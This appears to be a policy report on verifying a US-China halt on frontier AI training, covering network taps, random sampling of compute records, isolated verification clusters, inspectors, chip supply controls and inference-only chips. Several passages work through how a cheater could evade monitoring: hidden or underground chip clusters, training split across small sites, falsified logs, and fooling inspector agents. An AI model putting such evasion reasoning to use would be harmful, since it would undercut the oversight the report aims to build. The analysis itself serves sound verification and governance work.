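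3. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which declares what job each stretch of hashes belongs to. The verifier already has the hashes by then, so the operator can't change the record to fit the declaration.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator feeds the data into a small isolated cluster inside its own building.
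5. Machines in the isolated cluster compare the data with the hashes and the manifest. They run the declared computation again, compare the result with the recorded output, and check whether the agreement permits that kind of work.
6. The machines compare their verdicts, and only a brief answer in a format fixed beforehand leaves the cluster.

The operator fails the check outright if it can't supply the data or if the data don't match the hash. If the repeated computation produces a different output, the parties investigate, because the operator may have made a false declaration or some equipment may have malfunctioned. They also investigate if the machines in the isolated cluster produce different results from one another, and in that case no verdict is sent out of the building.

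AI chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. To make a computation exactly repeatable, the operator therefore has to record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests were processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during inference, so Cankaya thinks the extra record-keeping would be light.

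The verifier needs to repeat very little of the work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records, regardless of the data center's size. The example cluster performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month. If the verifier sampled records in proportion to the compute they cover and all 3,000 checks found nothing false, it could be 95% confident that false records covered less than about 10^23 FLOP, or one-hundredth of a permitted run. Both results assume that the taps record everything and that a check on a false record always exposes it.

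Random checks might still miss the few moments that show whether one run continued another. One of the rules Cankaya suggests would help by requiring developers to commit by hash to every saved version of a model and to the training data used between versions. The manifest would show where each run began, so the verifier could ask specifically for the records from that point and compare them with the end of the previous run.

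### Why the two sides need no common chip

Many security systems rely on one chip that everyone trusts. Rival states would struggle to agree on such a chip, because a manufacturer can hide changes that even a laboratory is unlikely to find. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

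The design instead puts at least three sets of equipment from different suppliers in the isolated cluster: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. Every set receives the same data, and no result leaves the cluster unless their outputs match. The verifier can rely on the result because its own equipment produced it too, and the operator can be confident that its secrets stay inside because it sees everything that goes out.

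Repeating a large model's computations requires fast AI chips, which no party can fully trust. Each party therefore controls them with a small, simple computer that it trusts. This computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the operator's declared output, so the chips can't simply return the expected answer without doing the computation.

The parties only have to inspect the same hardware where it directs the signals. A simple fiber splitter is made of fused glass strands that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

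### How much of this works for training

Cankaya's example follows an inference request, which is easier to check than a training run. For inference, a monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the heaviest traffic stays inside it, so little more than requests, answers and files has to pass through the tap. For training, the group may have to include every chip in the run. Otherwise the taps must read the fast internal links, which carry far more data. Engineers are still investigating whether optical splitters work at those speeds under realistic conditions.

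*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tap in more detail. It places the tap where a data center connects to the outside world and concentrates on inference for outside customers. A tap there doesn't directly prevent a hidden computation, but it should stop the operator from secretly sending the results out through the monitored cables. The design doesn't cover finding undeclared chips, guarding the building or repeating the computations, so other parts of the regime have to.

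Memory checks could provide further evidence. A verifier requests randomly chosen pieces of data that should be in a server's memory, and times the reply. A server reads its own working memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. The verifier can also fill the memory with random data and test samples of it, to show that there is no room for an undeclared model. Clearing the working memory of a whole group of servers this way would take tens of minutes, and clearing their storage drives would take hours. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a probe elsewhere on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's.

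Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated cluster. They prove mathematically that a computation ran as claimed and reveal nothing else about it. They are slow. One research system needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. But even slow proofs are useful if the verifier checks a random sample of the inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, out of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the inference broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would require about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if the proofs keep scaling as they have so far.

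Verification technology is therefore most developed for inference, which can continue during a halt, and less developed for the large training runs that would follow. A verification regime could work well throughout the halt and still not be ready to monitor training when it resumes.

### Data centers that can only run models

Retrofitting a data center to run only inference would reduce the workload verification the parties need. Engineers would divide the chips into groups, each large enough to run a finished model, and remove or slow the links between groups. Inspectors would check that nobody had restored the links.

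This works because training requires groups to exchange far more data than inference does, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose many groups jointly train a model with a trillion parameters and store each parameter's adjustment in two bytes. Each group must then exchange at least two terabytes with the others in every round of adjustments. During inference, only text has to leave the group. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. A group producing 100,000 tokens a second would therefore send out about 20 megabytes a second. If engineers capped the link at ten times that rate, inference would have ample bandwidth, but one exchange for training would take almost three hours. In an ordinary training cluster, a whole round might take seconds.

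The cap needs a wide margin because better algorithms could reduce how much data chips have to exchange during training. The cap also would not prevent smaller training runs within a group. At 40% of peak speed, 300 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 96 days. Choussat and Khoja claim only that such a data center could not do pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A halt with a low threshold would have to combine the retrofit with taps or inspectors.

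The parties could leave most data centers in this condition after the halt and license only a few sites for training. Those few sites would need full workload verification before training resumed, while the rest would need only cable inspections and some monitoring. This is a much smaller project than equipping every data center in the world for full verification.

### Research, and the people who inspect it

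Some agreements would also restrict research, as MIRI's treaty does. Choussat and Khoja suggest how inspectors could enforce such rules inside a company. Inspectors would find the jobs using the most compute and check whether they were for making models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents work on their own, track how much compute the company uses to run models for itself, and forbid AI systems from starting training runs. For post-training, which refines a model after its main training, inspectors could check which skills the data were meant to improve. An agreement might, for example, allow work on safety or medicine but stop work on general coding ability.

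These checks work best when the research uses a lot of compute. An important idea can come from a small experiment or a page of mathematics, and no network tap would identify it. Finding it would depend on the other methods in MIRI's treaty, such as interviews and whistleblowers. Nobody can state their success rates as confidently as those of random sampling. Software might help with the volume of records. Cankaya describes early versions of inspector agents, AI systems that read records of a computation and judge what it was for, but considers it an open problem to make them reliable against an operator who wants to mislead them. This part is probably the hardest of the five to bring to an agreed standard.

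Every other part also needs trained people to guard the sites, examine the optical components, question employees and investigate alarms. No existing inspection body has authority over both American and Chinese AI data centers. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, including leave. If each country had 50 sites with ten posts at each, the other would need 2,500 people to cover them. The most skilled would come from the same small pool as the researchers they were inspecting.

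### The case for relying on inspectors

Choussat and Khoja think governments could verify a slowdown with people alone, through what they call whole-lab inspection. The US and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access to offices and data centers. The inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips.

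Choussat and Khoja argue that companies already collect most of the necessary evidence. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors would only need permission to read these records, and could use AI systems to search them. Inspectors could also stand next to the staff and ask what a job was for. A large forbidden training run would involve many people and machines over weeks, so Choussat and Khoja compare hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

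Choussat and Khoja concede that inspection would expose trade secrets to the rival country, but doubt that it would change much. Employees move between companies and publish their work, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. A country that refused inspection and raced ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway. It would also risk export controls or sabotage, because the chip supply chain is fragile.

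They also have a precedent. For more than two decades, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads, including during the collapse of the Soviet Union. Choussat and Khoja believe that joint inspection could sustain many years of delay while the two countries develop more advanced verification. On this view, governments mainly lack political will, and waiting for tamper-proof instruments gives them an excuse to keep racing.

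Much of this is persuasive for the halt itself, since inspectors can confirm that a cluster is off or that engineers have cut its fast links. The comparison with warheads fits that task better than it fits permitted training, because a warhead remains a warhead between visits, while the same chips can do a permitted job in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon. Inspectors would have to rely on logs from the company's own systems to learn what the chips did between visits. An employee who noticed false logs might report them to an American regulator, but reporting a government's own secret project to a foreign inspector would be far riskier. Network taps would help because the verifier receives its evidence before the operator writes any explanation.

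Secrecy is also a serious obstacle. A government that suspects a rival of stealing some of its companies' secrets may still be unwilling to sign a law that gives the rival access to nearly all of them. The country that is behind would also learn more from this access than the country that is ahead. A government would be even more reluctant to admit inspectors where its military or intelligence agencies use the same chips, though Cankaya's design tries to keep those agencies' data inside the building. Secrecy would be a much smaller obstacle under Plan A, which makes AI research public anyway.

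The amount of training matters too. When training first resumes, there might be five licensed sites, each with one large run, and a few hundred inspectors could follow every run closely. Years later there might be thousands of runs, and inspectors would have to choose which ones to examine. Automated checks scale better, because the number of samples needed does not rise with the amount of computation.

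Choussat and Khoja are probably right that the parties could resume a small amount of training without new technology, provided both accept very intrusive inspection. An agreement could allow this as a first stage, and raise the limit on training only as taps and isolated clusters replace the logs. Governments that refuse such inspection would have to wait for the equipment before they resume training.

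### When one party is not convinced

Suppose engineers have installed every tap, the isolated clusters are running, and inspectors are at their posts, but one government says it is still not convinced. Is the regime ready?

Readiness depends on what the checks can detect, not just on whether they are installed, and the government may also have honest doubts about that. Suppose one repeated computation in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, such as a faulty memory chip. A site that performs 3,000 checks a day would have about 110 false alarms a year, and 20 sites would have about 2,200. Investigators might explain all but 15 and be unable to tell whether those came from broken equipment or from cheating. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can always blame a malfunction, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation. He leaves the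 investigation procedure for others to design, but thinks the parties must agree on one before they use the system.

The definition of readiness therefore has to state how many unexplained alarms are tolerable. It should also require any objecting government to identify which rule the checks fail to enforce, and by how much. The parties would then repeat the relevant test within a fixed period. Readiness would depend only on whether the system met all the agreed figures, not on how much equipment was in place or whether every government was convinced.

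That government could still refuse to let training resume, or leave the agreement. It might suspect that its rival has chips at an undeclared site, and better results from the declared sites would not reassure it. The parties would have to treat this suspicion as a separate complaint, with its own right to inspect the suspected site. Otherwise, one country could postpone the restart indefinitely by raising a suspicion that the installed equipment was not designed to resolve.

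## How long simple controls can hold a halt

The holding time lasts from the first day of the halt until someone completes a frontier training run, in secret or in the open. How soon a secret run could finish depends on how many chips the stopgap controls miss and how quickly the compute needed for training falls. An open run depends on politics, because either superpower could expel the inspectors and switch its clusters back on. The verification regime has to be ready before the holding time ends.

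### What each control stops

Controls on the chip supply affect only future chips. If every factory stopped making AI chips tomorrow, existing data centers would run as before. Supply controls keep a cheater from adding to its stock or replacing chips that fail.

Site monitoring deals with chips that already exist. Meters and inspectors keep the owners of declared clusters from training on them. Investigators also have to search for undeclared clusters, which have no meters or inspectors.

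In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked which of these tasks would become impossible first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They compared the measures in eight proposed agreements. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared sites even if a violation needs few chips, since in the worst case someone can cut the power to the whole building. They also think governments could keep tracking new chips from the factory, although stealing enough for a violation in transit would get easier.

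Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites breaks down first. Smaller data centers look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to check. Yet the eight proposals mostly cover chips in declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking considers only technical feasibility and specialized AI chips, not politics or consumer hardware.

The two kinds of control support each other. If governments track every new chip from the first day, they have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the halt. After that, the hidden stock can only shrink, as chips wear out.

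### The narrow points in the chip supply

Factories make advanced chips with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three Berkeley professors write in Mint that shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML relies on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

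The Dutch government requires a permit to export these machines. They also have remote kill switches, meant mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to such chokepoints by the campaign group PauseAI.

The later steps are almost as concentrated. TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. None of these companies is Chinese, but China has some leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which the industry also needs.

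A few governments could therefore stop the production of the most advanced AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which describes its ideas as first drafts, estimates that a country trying to replace the whole supply chain would probably need more than a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. As training gets cheaper, older and simpler chips could become good enough, which would make a secret factory more feasible. It would still be easier to find than the data center that used its chips.

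*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also rates new chips as much easier to track than chips already sold. Tracking would become much harder if production spread to many more factories, or if someone found a way to make AI chips without enormous plants, though the second possibility is speculative. Controls on the supply of new chips could plausibly last ten years, so the weak point is the chips that already exist when the halt begins.

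### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

American export controls offer some evidence of how well governments can withhold chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

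Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing from legitimate channels, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then raised that total, based on a guess that such reports capture about a quarter of all diversion (plausibly 10% to 80%), and lowered it because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. This gave about 530,000. The second method used reports on the gray market inside China, multiplying the number of vendors by their likely sales, and gave about 700,000.

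Both methods rest on guesses about unseen trade, and some chips probably appear in the evidence for both, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk published an earlier estimate of the total, 452,000, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

In one large case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. American rules require exporters to trace their customers down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds remaining gaps in enforcement and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries.

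A joint halt should leak less than this, because it would oblige Beijing to stop the trade in smuggled chips, which isn't illegal in China now. But if Beijing intended to cheat, it would already have hundreds of thousands of chips whose locations American officials don't reliably know. Hiding 1.5% of them would be enough for the 10,000-chip cluster in the example below.

China also makes its own AI chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures. The alleged diversions equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made at home, so those two sources together had supplied roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Domestic production alone must have been smaller than that.

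William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and one of the writers in Mint, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan says that China is working aggressively to make nearly every major part of the chip supply chain at home, and that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese labs to find ways to get more out of the ones they have.

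Chinese production matters most in a halt that China has not joined, because nobody would be inspecting SMIC's factories. Fithian thinks that other countries could greatly slow an openly expanding Chinese AI industry, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one. In a joint halt, inspectors would need the same access to Chinese factories as to TSMC's.

### Chips that nobody declares

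Public records show who owns most AI chips, but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centers that house 15% of these chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence services should be able to find a much larger share.

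Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

Tax records could narrow this gap. Fithian points out that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will certainly report the purchase, because otherwise it loses a large deduction. These records should expose a company that wants to hide chips from its government, but they would do little to expose a government hiding chips from a rival, since that government controls the tax office.

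The remaining method is to look for the data centers themselves. Satellites can reliably detect those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Analysts recognize a data center mainly by its cooling equipment, which an owner could put underground.

An underground site still needs power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* uses the example of Cheyenne Mountain, the American military complex in Colorado. Its diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips, but continuous training would use roughly one tank truck of fuel a day. At a busy military base, that might pass unnoticed unless someone already suspected the site. A site with 200,000 chips would need 20 trucks a day, which would be hard to explain.

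A cheater could also divide the chips among several buildings. Twenty sites of 500 chips would each draw about half a megawatt, far below what satellites can reliably detect. The sites would then have to exchange training data over long-distance lines. The two-terabyte exchange in the earlier example would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit line. The cheater could reduce the delay by exchanging data less often. *The Closing Window* warns that better methods of distributed training would make untracked chips more dangerous.

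### Training that needs less compute each year

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. Published estimates of the yearly improvement include about threefold (the figure Scher and colleagues use for their treaty), about sixfold, and 16- to 60-fold.

If the number of chips needed for a run falls threefold each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years. It would need about 460 at a sixfold rate and 24 at a 16-fold rate. At 60-fold, it would need only half a chip, which suggests that nobody should project the highest estimate forward for long.

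The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. A narrow estimate would include only better training algorithms, while a broader one would also include better data and learning from a stronger model's answers, which lets a company that is behind catch up cheaply. A hidden project trying to pass the frontier would mostly lose that last advantage, because no stronger model would exist to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore probably more relevant to a halt, though a sixfold rate can't be ruled out.

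A halt would slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. Many ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, and nobody could test them at full scale while frontier training was banned. In the discussion of *AI 2040* that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter claimed, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute is available. If so, a halt would remove much of what drives that progress. Participants disagreed about whether a small laboratory could find a method that needs far less compute.

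A ban on research would slow progress further. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that most scientists obey the law when there are real penalties, and that the people able to improve frontier algorithms probably number in the hundreds or low thousands. Governments could make it illegal to run certain experiments, or to publish the results without a license. Social pressure might help too. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, biologists voluntarily gave up certain experiments they thought too risky.

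However, officials would find a research ban hard to enforce where it mattered most. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a cheater who does forbidden research on secret chips and uses the results in larger training runs. Checks on monitored chips can't reveal the secret research. AI models could also help with the research. A finished model runs on relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every cluster in the world to be confident that nobody was using one this way.

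Nobody has measured how fast algorithms would improve under a ban. The lowest rate in the following example, 1.5-fold a year, is an assumption about a ban that works well. At that rate, researchers would need about 2.7 years to make the progress they would make in one year at the threefold rate.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a cheater has hidden a stock of chips that delivers *C* FLOP a year, and wants to complete a run that would take *F* FLOP with the methods known when the halt began. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years each operation accomplishes as much as *g*^*t* operations did at the start. Adding up this improving output until it equals *F* gives the time the cheater needs:

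*T* = ln(1 + (*F*/*C*) × ln *g*) / ln *g*

With 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed, *C* is about 1.25 × 10^26. The smaller target for *F* in the table is 5 × 10^26, a 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and the larger is ten times that.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Years to reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 40 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.4 | 7.0 |
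| 3-fold | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The larger target is probably the better guide to a halt that started now. Fithian guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If those had been H100s at 40% of peak speed, the total would be 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, but newer chips are considerably faster. A cheater would also have to surpass Astra to gain more than a copy of what others already have.

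Without any efficiency gains, 10,000 chips would be almost harmless, since the larger run would take 40 years. At threefold gains, a run ten times as large takes only about two years longer, so finding nine-tenths of a hidden stock would delay a run by the same two years. At 1.5-fold gains, the delay would be more than four and a half years. Searching for hidden chips is therefore worth much more if governments also slow research.

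These figures illustrate how the quantities interact and are not forecasts. The formula, for example, allows the cheater to adopt each improvement mid-run, which is often impossible. If the cheater had to fix its methods at the start, its best plan would be to wait about a year for better ones and then train. The smaller run would then take 3.7, 2.3 and 1.7 years at the three rates, rather than 2.4, 1.5 and 1.2.

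The formula also underestimates how well the halt would hold because it leaves out other obstacles to a secret project. The project would spend part of its compute on experiments and failed runs. Its chips would wear out, and it would have to recruit skilled people who could keep a secret. Inspectors might also find it. If they had a 30% chance of finding it each year, a project that needed three and a half years would have only a 29% chance of staying hidden until it finished.

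The estimates leave out some things that would help the cheater. It could start from a stolen or openly available model instead of training one from nothing, or smuggle in more chips. It might also start with far more than 10,000 chips. Satellites might miss roughly that many at a single site, and a government could have ten such sites. Together they would finish the larger run in the times given for the smaller one.

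### Why the published estimates differ

The Berkeley professors writing in Mint are part of a larger group of researchers who think a pause could last "a decade or more". The AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for a hidden project under Plan A, but expects only one year from a halt by the United States alone.

If only the United States halted, China could train openly with all its chips until it passed the American models. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. It expects catching up to take longer because Chinese companies now get much of their progress from American algorithms and from training on American models' answers, and they would have less to copy if American models stopped improving.

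The Berkeley estimate assumes that both countries take part. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved models, while governments phased out the old chips. The estimate also assumes a thorough census of existing chips. The group says that how long the halt could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Its members argue that to go well beyond models like Astra, a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. This is a good argument for the first years of a halt, but it weakens steadily because each gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips a cheater needs. By the formula above, 10,000 hidden chips would reach a run 35 times the size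 of the Grok 4 estimate in ten years, even at 1.5-fold gains. Holding a halt for a full decade therefore seems to require a very effective research ban or a very small hidden stock of chips.

Plan A's figure seems generous at first. Epoch AI's numbers imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 1.5% stayed hidden, as the AI Futures Project expects, the cheater would have 330,000. If the cheater could gather and power them, they could finish the larger run in the table within a year at any of the three rates of improvement. At 1.5-fold gains, the hidden chips would need ten years only if the target were about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 1,000 times the Grok 4 estimate.

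The difference is in the endpoint, because the AI Futures Project asks when a secret project could dominate the world, which takes much more than one record-breaking model. Plan A also lets legal training resume, so the secret project has to overtake models that keep improving. Under a strict halt, the best legal models stop improving, and a hidden project with the same chips would surpass them much sooner. Plan A's decade therefore can't be used as an estimate of how long the halt before it could hold.

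In the discussion of *AI 2040*, another commenter gave a longer estimate for a version of Plan A that would severely restrict the supply of compute and let research continue, slowed by the shortage. The commenter thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but did not show how. A delay that long would require the cheater's target to be very distant, or algorithmic progress to depend almost entirely on large amounts of compute.

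For a joint halt with a good initial search, a reasonable planning range for the holding time is about two and a half to seven years, based on the larger target. Reaching the upper end requires an effective research ban. If a government hid several hundred thousand chips before the halt began, the holding time could be less than a year, regardless of research progress.

### How long governments keep an agreement

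The halt could also end because a government decided to leave, even if every chip were accounted for. The United States agreed to the Iran nuclear deal under one president and withdrew under the next. A halt that began in 2027 would have to last through a change of American president in January 2029. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to abandon than a deal between two leaders, but it would take longer to conclude.

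Friedman reported a 48% risk that Plan A would fail within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of failure would be 12% in the first two years and 28% in the first five. The early risk is probably higher than that, because the halt would cost companies the most in those years and the inspectors would have the least experience.

The Berkeley professors are more hopeful. They argue that the two countries would be in a repeated game, where a government that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of future cooperation. They cite the history of nuclear weapons containment as a reason to try, although they concede that leaders in both countries may lack the patience. The argument works if cheating brings a modest gain, but it is much weaker if a government believes one successful run would give it a permanent lead, because it would have little reason to care about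 future cooperation.

Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten that if training a dangerous model eventually takes no more than a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement between distrustful rivals can work, since either could hide a few scattered machines. He says some cheap measures could delay that point, but preventing it altogether might require authoritarian-seeming interventions or a general slowdown of economic progress. He therefore wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

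Governments could lose confidence in the agreement before anyone violated it. If American analysts calculated that hidden Chinese chips could finish a frontier training run in the fourth year, the president might leave the agreement in the third, even if no such chips existed.

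## Making new chips during the halt

A search for hidden chips covers those that exist when the halt begins, but governments also have to decide what factories may make from then on. They could stop production of AI chips altogether, or let it continue and have every new chip sent to a monitored site. They could also allow only governable hardware, meaning chips with a built-in way to check or limit their use. Such chips might need a license to keep running, or they might run finished models but be practically useless for training new ones.

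The choice determines how much compute the public has during the halt and how much training power each country would have if the halt collapsed.

### What the factories may make

A complete stop is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors only have to confirm that a few factories have stopped making AI chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that chip factories are much harder to hide than data centers. It is right that factories are hard to hide, but it exaggerates how easy it is to hide a large data center, which satellites can find. But under a complete stop, nobody could expand AI services or replace a chip that failed.

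*The Closing Window* describes a plan, based on MIRI's treaty, in which production continues but only monitored data centers receive new chips. Users lose no supply, but the new chips can train models, so the halt depends on the monitoring inside those data centers. If the parties stopped trusting that monitoring, they could, as a last resort, power the chips down and let a rival's inspectors confirm the shutdown. This would also stop the chips from running inference, and the loss would grow with every year of new production.

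Chips with built-in verification would give governments more control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that needs regular licenses. The chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs that number with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old license. If each of about 1,000 blocks on a chip needed two licenses a day, as one calculation in the paper assumes, the chip would stop within about half a day of the authority refusing to sign.

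Rival governments would have to agree on who holds the secret key. A chip could require signatures from both, but then either government could shut down the other's AI services by withholding its signature. A license also doesn't show what a chip is computing, so the authority would still need workload verification to decide which chips to license.

Such chips are also some way from production. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reported in July that most proposals for enforcing limits inside a chip were still policy ideas, not circuits engineers could build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feasibility of various mechanisms but doesn't estimate how much chip area, electricity use and manufacturing complexity they would add. Chipmakers would want those estimates before redesigning their products.

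### The hardwired pause

The most detailed recent proposal relies on chips that can only run models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explain the proposal in that article. They also wrote the Mint article on the pause with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

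Under the plan, factories would switch to making inference-only chips. As production of the new chips grew, governments would phase out the old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the AI race.

An inference-only chip can leave out much of what training requires. For inference, a chip only calculates forward from a request to an answer, but for training it must also work backward from each error to find out how to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and then adjust them. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of chip designs, reports that these steps require additional operations, more memory, and greater numerical precision. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. Designers could also make it run only approved models that had passed safety standards.

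Restricting a chip to inference is difficult because training and inference share their main operation, multiplying large tables of numbers. The survey notes that chips built around this operation can do many kinds of training if they also have fast communication and flexible software. A skilled programmer might therefore be able to train a model on a loosely restricted inference chip, though inefficiently. To prevent this, designers would have to limit the software or the links between chips as well. Governments should pay skilled teams to try to train models on such a chip before relying on its design.

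*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a much stricter design, in which an AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure and has only the instructions needed for inference. The design is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, but the same restrictions would make training harder. The agenda listed the chip as a suggested research project in July 2026, so governments can't assume that factories could soon produce it in large numbers.

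The paper's estimate of about ten years is based on the narrow chip supply and the scale of frontier training. A decade seemed too long for the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips unless governments also restricted research very effectively, but that calculation didn't account for chips wearing out. If 20% of the hidden chips fail each year and the cheater can't replace them, the larger run takes 11.6 years instead of 7.0 when algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient each year, and 4.1 years instead of 3.5 when they become three times as efficient. Stopping production could therefore make a ten-year halt plausible, but only if algorithms also improve slowly. A 20% failure rate may also be too high for well-maintained chips.

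For years, the world would still be full of chips that can train AI models. Fithian says governments would register the vast majority of them and set up data centers in ways that make training hard. He acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable, but he thinks crude tools could be enough at first because a cheater would have so many chips to disguise.

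*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets a higher standard for checks on inference. Its author would be confident that the checks slowed training substantially only if they accounted for more than 95% of all computation, wiped the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeated enough of the outputs to leave less than 0.01% of the outgoing capacity for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that had done any of these. Cankaya estimates that clearing the working memory of a whole group of servers takes tens of minutes, so wiping it every few minutes looks impractical with that method.

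Fithian's argument is weaker for a country with a very large fleet of chips. If a country had five million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 95% of their work, the remaining 5% would equal the work of 250,000 chips. That would be enough for a frontier training run, although using it for one would still require an elaborate deception.

The hardwired pause would also do little to prepare for the end of the halt. In a December post, *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) cautions against putting most technical and political effort into checks that confirm only inference is happening. Inference-only chips could sustain a halt for years while the tools for supervising training remained unfinished. The hardwired pause would still allow some training. The Mint article suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could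 use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

### A chip with one model etched into it

At least one company already makes a strict kind of inference-only chip. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, has permanently built Meta's eight-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip. The HC1 therefore doesn't have to fetch the model's weights from memory each time it uses them, as an ordinary chip does.

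*Hardwired*, a profile of Taalas, reports the company's claim that its HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. Taalas puts the cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, compared with about two cents for similar open models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nobody had published an independent test when the profile appeared.

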